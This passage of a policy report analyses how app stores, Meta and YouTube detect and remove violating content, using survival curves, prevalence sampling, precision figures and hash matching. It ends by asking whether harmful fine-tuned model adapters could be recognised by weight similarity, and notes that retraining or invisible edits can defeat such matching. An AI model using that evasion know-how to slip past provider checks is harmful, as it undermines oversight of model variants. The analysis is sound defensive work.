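The evidence is better for browser extensions, because Google publishes a label for each one that leaves the store. The label shows whether the developer withdrew the extension or Google took it down for malware, a policy violation or a minor policy violation. In *Did I Vet You Before?*, Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador (2024) collected these labels and checked the store daily from March 2020 to March 2024. Of the 366,617 extensions in their dataset, 52% had left the store by the end of that period. Google had taken down 79% of the extensions that left.

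The researchers then looked for violations that Google might have missed, using a tool they called SimExt. It works in three steps:

1. The tool reads the file in which an extension declares its permissions and other properties. It also examines the code, and runs it in a simulated browser, to list the browser functions it uses.
2. It writes these features out as text and passes them through a language model, which turns each extension into a list of 768 numbers. Extensions with similar features get similar numbers.
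3. A clustering program groups extensions that lie close together. If Google has taken down at least one member of a group, the researchers suspect all the others.

The researchers tested the tool on 110 pairs of similar extensions and 110 pairs of different ones. It had a precision of 85% and a recall of 80%. These figures may overstate the tool's performance, since the researchers used its output to find some of the pairs.

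SimExt put 100,957 extensions in suspect groups. Google had taken down 72,699 of them, developers had withdrawn 11,237, and 17,021 were still available. If all 17,021 broke the rules, Google had caught 81% of the violating extensions that developers had not withdrawn. This figure does not measure the store's recall, because SimExt cannot find violations that resemble nothing Google has taken down, and it flags some extensions on thin evidence. For example, one group held 878 extensions made with an official Google tool for turning a website into a full-screen display. Google had taken down 102 of them, and 717 were still published. Moreno and colleagues acknowledge that extensions like these need a closer look.

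### What a survival curve adds to a removal count

Of the extensions that Google eventually removed, 59% had been in the store for more than a year. Google removed only 13% within a month and 4% within a week. These percentages exclude the suspected violations that nobody had removed. To include them, the researchers used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a trial.

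Suppose, for example, that a store contains ten bad extensions and removes four on day 30 and two on day 200. The other four are still up when the study ends, two after only 100 days and two after 400. The removal count is six, and their median time to removal is 30 days, which looks fairly quick.

A survival curve, here the standard Kaplan–Meier estimate, gives the share of items still available after each length of time. It begins at 1. At each removal time, one multiplies the current value by

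1 − d/n,

where d is the number of items removed at that age and n is the number still up and under observation just before. On day 30 the curve falls to 1 − 4/10, or 0.6. The two extensions observed for only 100 days then drop out of the calculation, because nobody knows what happened to them later. That leaves four on day 200, and two of those go, so the curve falls to 0.6 × (1 − 2/4), or 0.3. It first drops below one half on day 200. The median survival time is therefore 200 days, not 30.

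The study's medians were as follows.

| Extensions | Median survival |
|---|---|
| Malware | 282 days |
| Minor policy violations | 443 days |
| Other policy violations | 743 days |
| All suspected violations, including those still published | 581 days |

Google seems to act faster on malware, but 282 days, or about nine months, is still a long time to leave it available. The true figure may well be higher. Only extensions that Google has taken down have a malware label, so the 282 days presumably exclude malware that it never found. The researchers also counted from the latest version, although an earlier one may have broken the same rule.

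The figure for policy violations needs more caution because some extensions were allowed when they appeared. In June 2021 Google banned collections of very similar extensions, giving wallpaper extensions as an example. Extensions that change the new-tab page, typically to show such wallpapers, made up 83% of those in the 65 largest suspect groups. If one appeared in 2019 and Google removed it in late 2021, the study would count more than two years, though the rule was only a few months old.

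The labels are also unreliable. Google gave some nearly identical wallpaper extensions different labels, including malware. The researchers inspected 90 malware-labelled extensions that had at least 100,000 users and were missing from VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs. In 29 cases they could not find a clear reason for the label. Google may have had evidence they lacked, or it may have been wrong. The gap between 282 and 743 days is therefore only a rough measure of how much faster Google handles serious harm.

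Survival time also ignores the number of people affected. Half of the extensions that had left the store had 12 users or fewer at the last count, while one group of wallpaper extensions lasted only two months but gathered more than 150 million users. A store could improve its median survival time by quickly deleting thousands of unused extensions while a popular one stayed up. Multiplying users by days would better reflect exposure.

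An extension can also remain in people's browsers after it leaves the store. Chrome automatically disables extensions that Google has labelled as malware. But Moreno and colleagues found that if a developer withdraws an extension before Google detects the malware, the extension never gets the label and installed copies keep working.

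## How Meta removes posts and measures its mistakes

Apple and Google check an app before the public can install it. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, mostly lets people publish first and removes posts later. It also handles far more items than the stores do. Users produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content on the two platforms in the third quarter of 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). The report also includes an estimate of how many of Meta's removals were mistakes, which the app stores' reports lack.

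### From posting to appeal

When someone posts, software checks the item against Meta's Community Standards. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes three kinds of tool. Rate limits stop accounts from posting at the speed of a bot. Matching software recognises copies of known violations. Classifiers, which are models trained on reviewers' past decisions, estimate how likely a new item is to break a rule. The system may then leave the item alone, show it to fewer people, remove it or send it to a human reviewer. Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) explained that software may remove an item that it rates as nearly certain to break a rule, while people review the less certain cases.

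Users can also report posts. According to Meta (2024), reviewers used to spend most of their time on these reports, many of which concerned minor or acceptable posts. Software now decides some reports by itself and ranks the items that need human review. The ranking depends on how much harm a post could do, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. This is a sensible use of limited staff, but a harmful post with few viewers may wait a long time.

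Before a new classifier can remove posts, Meta runs it on current posts to record what it would have done. Reviewers check those decisions. After launch, engineers monitor the number of removals, the number of appeals and the share of appeals that succeed, and investigate if any of these looks abnormal.

People can appeal when Meta removes their post or when it rejects their report about someone else's. The table shows removals of unpaid posts from Facebook in the EU in the first half of 2025.

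| Reason for removal | Posts removed | Removed by software | Appeals | Restored, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 94% | 396,344 | 55% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 49% | 197,216 | 12% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 15% | 312,166 | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 682,851 | 11% | 120,055 | 16% |
| All reasons | 23,800,120 | 81% | 2,253,559 | 35% |

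Meta had removed some of the restored posts before January, so the percentages are approximate, but it still reversed itself far more often than Apple, which restored 1.6% of the apps whose removal developers appealed. The high figure for nudity may mean that software makes more mistakes with nudity than with other content. But a second reviewer can also settle a question about nudity more easily than one about a hostile joke.

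### Estimating what users see

Meta's main measure of what it misses is prevalence, which it counts by views. Meta's *Prevalence* (2025) explains that staff sample views, examine the post shown in each and label it as violating or not.

Suppose Meta draws 20,000 views at random and finds that 20 showed nudity that breaks the rules. The estimated prevalence, p, is 20/20,000, or 0.10%. A different sample would give a slightly different answer, so statisticians attach a range. The usual 95% range is

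p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where n is the number of views in the sample. Here it runs from about 0.06% to 0.14%. Meta's published ranges are often much narrower, such as 0.10% to 0.11%. A simple random sample would need more than 1.5 million views to be that precise.

Meta reduces the work by sampling more heavily where it expects violations. Suppose 10% of all views are in Groups and 90% are in the main feed, and reviewers check 1,000 views from each. They find 10 violations in Groups (1%) and one in the feed (0.1%). Meta must weight each rate by that area's share of all views, which gives 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 0.1%, or 0.19%. Combining the samples without weighting would give 11 in 2,000, or 0.55%, almost three times as high.

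For very rare violations, Meta publishes only an upper limit. If reviewers checked 7,500 random views and found no terrorist propaganda, they could be 95% confident that the prevalence was below about 3/7,500, or 0.04%, though it might be far lower.

Prevalence reflects both slow removals and missed violations. Meta's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) lists four ways people come to see a violating post: they see it before anyone detects it, they see it while it waits for review, a reviewer wrongly leaves it up, or nobody ever detects it. A low prevalence therefore means users rarely see such posts, whatever the reason.

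The measure leaves out private conversations on Messenger and Instagram, which are the closest thing Meta has to one person's exchanges with a personal variant. It also requires a rule that labellers can apply. In May 2026, Meta (2026) told a UK parliamentary committee that it could not give a prevalence figure for misinformation the way it does for bullying.

### How both error figures can be true

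In the third quarter of 2025, Meta removed less than 1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram. It estimated the precision of those removals at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, which means around one removal in ten was a mistake. Meta also said that these mistaken removals made up less than 0.1% of all content.

Both can be true because they are shares of different totals. If a platform hosts 100,000 posts and removes 600, of which 60 were acceptable, then 10% of its removals were wrong. But it wrongly removed only 60 of 100,000 posts, or 0.06%. In general,

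share of all content wrongly removed = share removed × (1 − precision).

The second figure is small mainly because Meta removes so little. A platform that deleted 90 of every 100,000 posts at random would also stay below 0.1%, although nearly all its removals would be wrong. Precision is therefore a better measure of how well Meta judges posts, while the second figure measures the risk that an average post is wrongly removed.

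Even a small percentage of mistakes can add up to a large number. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* reports that Meta counted 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. If these figures cover the quarter, together they amount to roughly 570,000 a day.

Most of these mistakes probably go uncorrected. In the EU in the first half of 2025, Facebook's restorations equaled 3.3% of its removals. If its error rate there was close to the later worldwide figure of about 10%, appeals corrected at most a third of the wrongful removals. This comparison is rough because the two figures cover different periods and places.

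To estimate precision, Meta takes a sample of removed items and labels them again. Meta's *Precision* (2025) says that two people may check an item, with a third to break a tie, and that the measure covers most removals but not all. Apple and Google don't publish a second review of this kind. However, Meta's review relies on its own labellers applying its own rules. Outsiders cannot repeat the review, and a removal that correctly applies a bad rule counts as a success.

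The latest figures are slightly better. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026.

### A bug and a change in training

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a bug that more than doubled the number of false positives for "a very brief period" in the last quarter of 2025. It does not state how long the period was or how many posts were affected. If the bug lasted three days and exactly doubled the daily number of mistakes, the total for the quarter would have risen by only about 3%. A quarterly average can therefore hide a serious fault. Faulty software can also do more damage than a careless reviewer working through one queue, because it can make the same mistake on every post it checks.

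The same report shows a rise in the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the rise to better reviewer training and workflow changes, which altered how reviewers labelled the samples, so users may not have seen more of such content than before.

An increase of around half is large for a change in labelling. If the new labels are more accurate, the earlier figures were too low. For example, if the true prevalence was 0.10% and labellers recognised only 65% of violations, they would have measured 0.065%. Labelling mistakes can also make the figure too high. If nothing in a sample breaks the rules but labellers wrongly mark one view in 2,000, they will measure a prevalence of 0.05%. The published ranges account for sampling error but not for labelling mistakes.

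Meta gave the same explanation for several increases in the third quarter. Violent and graphic content later rose to 0.20–0.21% on Facebook, which Meta attributed to world events. When prevalence fell, Meta credited its technology, citing adjusted detection for a fall in violent content in late 2025 and large language models for a fall in nudity in 2026. Each explanation is plausible, but it is convenient for Meta that none of them traces a rise to its own work. Relabelling an old sample under the new training would show how much of a rise came from the change in measurement.

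### What precision leaves out

A platform can raise its precision by removing only the most obvious violations. Suppose 1,000 posts break the rules. A cautious system removes 300 posts, 285 of them correctly, so its precision is 95% but its recall is only 28.5%. A more aggressive system removes 900 posts, 720 of them correctly, so its precision is 80% and its recall is 72%. The choice between them depends on how much harm wrongful removals and missed violations do.

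Meta reports precision and prevalence, but neither measures recall, the share of all violations that it catches. A platform could have a prevalence of 0.1% because it stopped most violations, or because its users seldom broke the rules, even if it stopped very few violations.

Meta has sometimes promoted a number that looks like recall. In 2021, over 97% of the hate speech it removed was found by its software before any user reported it. This percentage covers only what Meta caught, so it could be just as high if the company had missed nearly everything. Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) acknowledged that this "proactive rate" does not show what the company misses, and recommended prevalence instead. Likewise, Meta removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them, but these figures do not show how many it missed.

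Outsiders can test whether Meta acts on violations by reporting ones they have found. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, reported 150 Instagram accounts and 103 posts that it linked to white supremacist networks, terrorist organisations and sellers of Nazi merchandise. Instagram removed 11 of the accounts and 8 of the posts (7.5% of the total), according to Jewish Insider's *Instagram fails to remove nearly all reported extremist content* (2026).

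The result is worrying because an experienced organisation was reporting serious material, but it doesn't measure Instagram's recall. The ADL chose the items, so they are not a random sample of violations, and Meta may have interpreted its rules differently from the ADL in some cases. The test also covered only material that was still online, so it excluded everything Instagram had already removed.

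### What European reports and appeals add

EU law requires large platforms to publish error indicators for their automated tools. Meta chose the automation overturn rate, the percentage of automated actions that it later reversed. The rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together in the first half of 2025.

Meta also publishes the rate for posts in each EU language, and all of these rates are higher than 4.1%. On Facebook they range from 5.9% for Slovenian to 24.7% for Maltese. An overall rate cannot be lower than all its parts, so the 4.1% must include actions that the language figures leave out. Those actions are probably account closures, since Meta's software closed about 146 million accounts in the EU in those six months. The headline rate of 4.1% is therefore probably a poor guide to the rate for posts.

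Weak software and too few speakers among the staff do not explain the differences between languages well. Meta (2025) reported an overturn rate for Italian of 23.1% on Facebook but 6.6% on Instagram. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), from the Danish government's Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, counted 2,961 Spanish-speaking moderators and three Estonian-speaking ones for the two platforms in the second half of 2025. Yet Facebook's earlier overturn rate was 20.6% for Spanish and 6.4% for Estonian. Estonian users may experience fewer mistakes, or they may have a harder time getting mistakes reversed.

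The Danish study also compared how often platforms act on reports of illegal content. Facebook took 9 actions for every 100 reported items and Instagram took 19, compared with 53 for YouTube and 64 for X. Facebook took 3 actions for every 100 items reported by "trusted flaggers", expert organisations whose reports get priority under EU law.

I would be wrong to read that last number as a plain measure of neglect.

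In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed content after 317 of 401 such reports, or 79%. Meta left out another 339 reports, none of which led to a removal, because it could not tell which platform they concerned. A fall from 79% to 3% within a year is so steep that a change in counting seems more likely than a change in behaviour. The EU introduced standard reporting templates in July 2025, and the Danish study reports finding errors and inconsistent figures. A low rate of action can also mean that many reports were unfounded.

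EU users can take a dispute to a certified body outside the platform. At one such body, Appeals Centre Europe, staff judge whether a platform followed its own rules. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026. The table shows how often staff disagreed with Meta after examining the content.

| | Meta removed the post | Meta left the post up |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 187 of 341 (55%) | 329 of 599 (55%) |
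| Instagram | 78 of 167 (47%) | 547 of 770 (71%) |

These results are consistent with a precision of around 90%, because people with a good case are more likely to pursue it. If one removal in ten is wrong, and people whose posts were wrongly removed are 11 times as likely to reach the centre as people whose posts were rightly removed, then 55% of the removals it reviews will be wrong. Campaign groups also submitted many of the complaints about posts that platforms left up. Three groups accounted for more than 1,000 of the cases that the centre reviewed across several platforms, and it sided with them 68% of the time.

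The figures show that many disputed decisions look wrong to an independent reviewer who applies the same rules. In one case, Meta removed a Czech photographer's artistic nude even though the photo complied with Meta's rule on blurring nipples. Meta restored it after the centre's decision.

But in 72% of its decisions across all platforms, the centre ruled for the user by default because the platform had not supplied the content for it to examine. The problem was worst for account suspensions. Users sent more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts, and Meta provided the content in fewer than 100. The centre's decisions are also not binding. Of the more than 1,000 decisions in the three groups' cases, it knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out.

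### Fewer removals and fewer mistakes

In January 2025, Meta decided to remove less content. It would keep searching for the most serious and illegal material, but would act on lesser violations only after a user reported them. It also relaxed some rules, including those on hate speech. By the second quarter, it had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

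That benefits the people whose posts stayed up, but it does not show that Meta's judgment improved. If a platform removes 75% fewer posts and remains just as accurate, it will make 75% fewer mistakes. Social Media Today made a similar objection. Removals may have fallen sharply, since the Danish study cites an analysis by Digitalt Ansvar which found that Meta cut moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025. Precision figures would help show whether Meta's judgment improved or it only removed fewer posts, but Meta first published them for the third quarter of 2025, so there are no earlier figures for comparison.

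Meta's better argument is that prevalence stayed roughly the same for most problems. SMEX (2025), a digital rights group, replied that the figures from before and after January are not comparable. This is true where the rules changed, because a post that would have counted as hate speech in 2024 but was allowed in 2025 no longer adds to prevalence, however many people see it. SMEX also suggested that prevalence looks low because Meta's systems now detect fewer violations. This is mistaken, because labellers examine a sample of views whether or not the systems flagged the posts. For rules that stayed the same, steady prevalence is fair evidence that the change did little harm on average.

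An average can still hide harm to particular groups. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found a sharp rise in threats and hate speech against American politicians after Meta reduced content moderation, according to Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. The timing alone does not show that Meta's decision caused the rise.

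Waiting for reports also requires an easy way to make them. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram lacked an accessible way to flag illegal content, according to The Irish Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to police illegal content online* (2025).

### From moderators to language models

Meta is now moving much of the work from people to large language models. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises to switch only where a model has consistently beaten the existing system in tests. People will still write the rules, evaluate the models and make the final decision on appeals against the loss of an account.

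In early results, one new system caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with a mistake rate over 60% lower. Another found 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no review team had caught. The new systems also cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the old ones handled about 80 languages. If these gains hold up in ordinary use, Meta could improve precision and recall at the same time.

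However, Meta did not publish the size of the tests or the recall it started from. Catching twice as much could mean going from 40% of violations to 80%, or from 5% to 10%. Meta has meanwhile cut its moderation staff for the EU, from about 7,700 in its March 2026 report to about 5,900 in the next one, according to Social Media Today. AI may explain the cut, but saving money is also an obvious motive. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) reports on workshops with 33 people who work on moderation inside and outside technology companies. Participants described chronic underinvestment in safety and business goals that conflict with it.

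Meta also plans to use AI to measure prevalence, which makes sense because violations are rare and human labelling is expensive. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest. The danger is that similar models will both remove posts and label the samples. If neither recognises a new coded insult, posts that use it will stay up and measured prevalence will not rise. Meta could guard against this by having people label a random part of each sample without seeing the model's answer.

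### Scam ads and revenue

Meta earns money only indirectly from ordinary posts, but advertisers pay it directly for ads. In late 2025, Reuters articles, reproduced in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, described internal Meta documents about what happened when action against scams threatened its ad income. Meta had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. It estimated that users saw 15 billion ads a day with clear signs of fraud.

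Meta banned an advertiser only if its software estimated at least a 95% chance that the advertiser was committing fraud. This threshold protects honest businesses, but it lets many probable fraudsters continue. Among 100 advertisers who each had a 90% chance of being fraudulent, about 90 would be fraudsters, and Meta would ban none. If banning an honest advertiser and keeping a fraudulent one were equally harmful, it would make sense to ban anyone more likely than not to be a fraudster. A 95% threshold is right only if the first error does 19 times as much harm as the second (0.95/0.05 = 19), which is hard to defend when victims of fraud can lose their savings.

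Advertisers below the threshold had to bid more to win ad space. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said these penalties were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive. He said tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue, so the policy probably reduced scams. But Meta still earned money from advertisers it suspected, and any honest ones among them paid more.

According to one document, the team that vetted advertisers in the first half of 2025 also could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million. Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads with higher legal risk, according to another document. If the limit was firm, the team could have blocked only ads that brought in less than 4% of that income. Stone said that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

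He also called the documents "a selective view" and said that the 10% estimate was rough and included many legitimate ads, but he gave no corrected number. He pointed to a 58% fall in user reports of scam ads over 18 months. That could reflect fewer scams, but users may also have given up on reporting them. In 2023, safety staff estimated that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of the roughly 100,000 valid reports about scam messages that users filed each week.

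Some scams did not break Meta's rules. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples, its staff found that only 23% were violations. The others, including ads for fake concert tickets, broke "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". A measure based on the rules would count leaving those ads up as correct and removing them as a mistake.

The clearest evidence about incentives comes from China, where businesses can advertise to users abroad. In the second half of 2024, a special team at Meta cut scams and other banned content from 19% to 9% of the company's ad revenue from China. Reuters reported that Meta disbanded the team after chief executive Mark Zuckerberg intervened, and by mid-2025 the share was back at about 16%. Stone replied that the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere. Even on that account, Meta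 had found a way to halve the share within six months and lost most of that gain after disbanding the team.

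## How platforms match copies of known items

Unlike Meta's classifiers, matching software recognises only copies of items that people have already judged. Comparing an item with a list takes little time or computing power, so platforms can check every upload. If the method worked for model weights, a provider that had found one harmful variant could block later copies without testing them.

### Exact and perceptual hashes

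A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. With an exact (cryptographic) hash, such as SHA-256, identical files always get the same code, and even a small change to a file produces a completely different one. A perceptual hash gives similar pictures similar codes, as *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) explains.

A grey picture might have eight pixels, each with a brightness from 0 (black) to 255 (white). One simple perceptual hash writes 1 for each pixel brighter than the picture's average and 0 for the others.

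| Picture | Brightness of the pixels | Perceptual hash | Digits that differ from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10, 20, 200, 210, 30, 190, 220, 15 | 00110110 | – |
| Fifth pixel slightly brighter | 10, 20, 200, 210, 31, 190, 220, 15 | 00110110 | 0 of 8 |
| Fifth pixel much brighter | 10, 20, 200, 210, 130, 190, 220, 15 | 00111110 | 1 of 8 |
| Another picture | 180, 25, 40, 200, 30, 20, 210, 190 | 10010011 | 4 of 8 |

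SHA-256 would give all four pictures unrelated codes, even though the first two look identical. A platform that uses the perceptual hash sets a threshold for a match. If it accepts differences of up to 20%, both edited versions match the original and the other picture does not.

A looser threshold catches more heavily edited copies but also more innocent pictures, a trade-off that *Digital Fingerprinting on Multimedia* (2024) describes. Attackers can also exploit the threshold by making invisible changes to a known image until its hash no longer matches, a problem that *Double Down on Defense* (2026) deals with.

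### From one decision to every copy

Meta stores its hashes in what it calls Media Matching Service banks. The fullest public account of them is the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a ruling by the body that Meta set up to hear appeals against its decisions. The process has four steps:

1. A reviewer identifies an image that belongs in a bank. For the banks on dangerous organisations, two reviewers must agree.
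2. Software converts the image into a hash and stores it in a bank for that rule.
3. Software compares new uploads with the bank and, if Meta chooses, scans older posts too.
4. When an image matches, software takes the action set for that bank. It may delete the post, add a warning screen or leave the post alone because reviewers have found the image acceptable.

Nobody has to review each copy, so one decision can settle thousands of cases. But matching works only after someone has made that decision. Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) describes a case in which a user reported an AI-generated image of an Indian public figure as pornography. Meta's system closed the report after 48 hours without a review, then closed the user's appeal. Meta removed the image and added it to a matching bank only after the Oversight Board took up the case.

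### The Colombian police cartoon

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon in a comment. It resembled the national police crest but showed three officers beating a person on the ground. Sixteen months later, Meta's software removed it because it matched an image in its bank of material related to criminal organisations. Only three people had viewed the comment, and nobody had reported it.

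The cartoon broke no rule. A reviewer had added it to the bank by mistake, and the requirement for two reviewers to agree evidently did not prevent this. The software then removed other copies across the platform. Of the 215 users who appealed, 210 (98%) succeeded. The user whose case reached the Board had lost the appeal when a reviewer upheld the removal under a different rule.

Each successful appeal restored one post but left the cartoon in the bank, where it could cause more removals. The appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but Meta still had not reviewed the entry a month later, when the Board raised the case. Meta then took the cartoon out of the bank and reversed the remaining removals. It would not let the Board publish the total number of removals, so the 215 appeals give only a minimum for that total.

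The software worked as designed and found real copies of the cartoon, so an audit that checked only whether the images matched would have found nothing wrong. The mistake could also have spread to other companies if Meta had shared the entry. CDT (2022), a digital rights group, noted in its comment on the case that Meta takes part in a hash database that companies share to counter terrorism, though the cartoon had probably come from an internal bank.

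The Board asked Meta to re-examine entries that lead to many successful appeals, set time limits for removing wrong entries and publish error rates for the banks. Meta partly accepted the first request in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023. Some teams were adopting an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses an entry after a small number of successful appeals until someone reviews it. Meta was also testing a tool to find patterns behind wrong matches, and its staff could move acceptable images to "ignore" banks so that software would not remove them again.

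The circuit breaker is the most useful of these changes because its automatic pause stops the damage before anyone responds, whereas the alert in the cartoon case depended on someone responding to it. However, the circuit breaker still needs people to appeal, and Meta did not say that every bank had one.

Meta said that some established banks removed heavily appealed entries within 48 hours, but it rejected a single time limit for all banks. It also declined to publish error rates for the banks, arguing that they would mislead without context. The precision figures that Meta began publishing in 2025 cover each platform as a whole, so a bank could be wrong most of the time without changing them much.

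### Content ID's 2.5 billion claims

YouTube's Content ID uses the same method for copyright, but rights holders supply the list. A record company, for example, uploads a reference recording and chooses whether to block other users' videos that match it, track their viewing figures or "monetize" them by taking the advertising income.

YouTube's latest copyright transparency report covers 2025. According to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, the report gives these figures:

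| Measure | 2025 |
|---|---|
| Content ID claims | 2,502,941,368 |
| Share of all copyright actions on YouTube | 99.48% |
| Claims that uploaders disputed | 12,840,608 (0.51%) |
| Disputes that uploaders won | 67.42% |

Software makes most of these claims, though rights holders can also make them by hand. Only 4,454 rights holders used the system during the year.

Uploaders successfully disputed about 8.7 million claims, or 0.35% of the total, but this share is not the error rate. The claimant, not YouTube, answers a dispute in the first round, and the claim expires if the claimant does nothing for 30 days. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reports that uploaders typically win because the claimant gives up the claim or misses the deadline, so some of those claims may have been valid. A claimant who rejects a dispute may also be wrong, and uploaders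 who appealed such rejections in 2025 won 75% of the time.

A bigger problem is that many people with a good case may never dispute a claim. Most claims leave the video online, so an uploader who earns nothing from it loses little. Disputing also carries a risk. YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims* says that a claim usually doesn't affect the uploader's channel, but its *Dispute a Content ID claim* says that the claimant can answer a dispute with a formal removal request. If that request is valid, YouTube takes the video down and gives the uploader a copyright strike, which can eventually lead to the loss of their channel.

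People seem to object more when more is at stake. Uploaders contested 9.9% of the removals that rights holders requested through YouTube's web form, almost 20 times the rate for Content ID claims. But the form also attracts more abuse, which explains some of the gap.

Other uploaders avoid the system altogether, and counts of disputes don't include the videos they decide not to make. Dergacheva and Katzenbach (2023), in *We learn through mistakes*, interviewed social media creators and found that most censored themselves, avoided certain material or adjusted their work before posting it. The creators feared copyright penalties and felt unable to use the appeal process.

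An independent test found far more errors than you would expect from the dispute rate. For *Out of Tune*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert uploaded several thousand private videos whose copyright status they knew. Content ID flagged 45% of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have flagged. The researchers considered the matching technology advanced and blamed the wrongful claims on "copyright trolls", who claim music they have no right to. They blamed the imbalances in general on YouTube's rules about who can use the system. As with the cartoon, the software can correctly match a recording to an entry that should not exist.

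The share of all claims that are wrong could be much lower than 45%. If 950 of 1,000 videos with music contained music that someone could validly claim, Content ID would flag about 523 of them and 23 of the other 50 at the rates in the test, so about 4% of its claims would be wrong. This mix is invented, but it shows how a system could have eight times as many wrongful claims as disputes.

### Who bears the cost of a wrong match

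The law gives YouTube more reason to worry about missing infringing copies than about wrongful claims. In the United States, a platform avoids damages for its users' uploads if it removes infringing material after a complaint and acts against repeat offenders. Viacom sued YouTube for $1 billion in 2007, the year Content ID launched. Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive goes further and makes platforms liable unless they make serious efforts to license works and keep infringing copies off their sites. *Mandate to overblock* (Dergacheva, 2023) recounts critics' warnings that this would force platforms to filter uploads automatically and remove too much.

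An uploader who faces a wrongful claim has much less power than a record company. EFF, an American digital rights group, argues that creators cannot pressure YouTube by leaving, because it has no real rival.

Payment reduces the conflict between YouTube and rights holders. In 2025, rights holders chose to monetize more than 90% of claims, and by the end of 2024 YouTube had paid them over $12 billion through Content ID. YouTube also takes a share of the advertising income, so both sides can profit if a matched video stays online. A wrongful claim therefore usually leaves the video online but takes the uploader's income from it. This is less serious than removal, but it gives dishonest claimants a reason to file.

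### Whether separately trained adapters match

Matching requires a known bad item and copies that stay measurably similar to it. A re-uploaded model file meets both conditions because its exact hash is unchanged. But any change to the weights changes the hash, as *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) points out. Recognising altered or retrained adapters would require something closer to a perceptual hash.

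One candidate is cosine similarity. An adapter changes the base model by adding BA to its matrices, so one can write all the entries of BA as a long list of numbers, u, do the same for another adapter to get v, and compute

cosine = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The numerator multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and the denominator divides out the sizes of the two lists. A cosine of 1 means the adapters change the weights in the same direction, and 0 means the directions are perpendicular. The comparison has to use the product BA, because anyone can replace B with BC and A with C⁻¹A, where C is any invertible matrix. This changes the numbers in the file but not the product or the model's behaviour.

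*Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera, 2026) compared 168 adapters for seven image models. Adapters trained separately on the same base model and task had an average cosine similarity of 0.42, compared with 0.014 for adapters trained on the same base model but different tasks.

The match can be much weaker in language models. Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) trained adapters twice on the same mathematics data with the same method, changing only the random seed, in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*. The cosine between the two runs ranged from 0.07 to 0.36, depending on the learning rate. The two adapters were still functionally the same solution, and averaging their weights hardly affected performance.

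This happens because A starts out as random numbers. A determines which input features the adapter responds to, so two runs begin with different selections. Nikolich and colleagues found that the main output directions of the two adapters still agreed at 0.99, while the input directions could agree at only 0.07. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) found an average cosine of 0.026 between seeds, although the adapters' effects on the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.93.

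A cosine as low as 0.07 could still indicate a match if unrelated adapters reliably score even lower. *Mostly Reading* (2026) compared 150 adapters trained on different documents and found an average cosine of 0.0066, with very little spread. But these studies used different models and different ways of averaging, so they don't supply a threshold that a provider could use.

In the same work, similarity between the documents explained only about 1.5% of the variation in similarity between the adapters. If this also holds for harmful material, two people who train on different collections of it could produce adapters that look almost unrelated.

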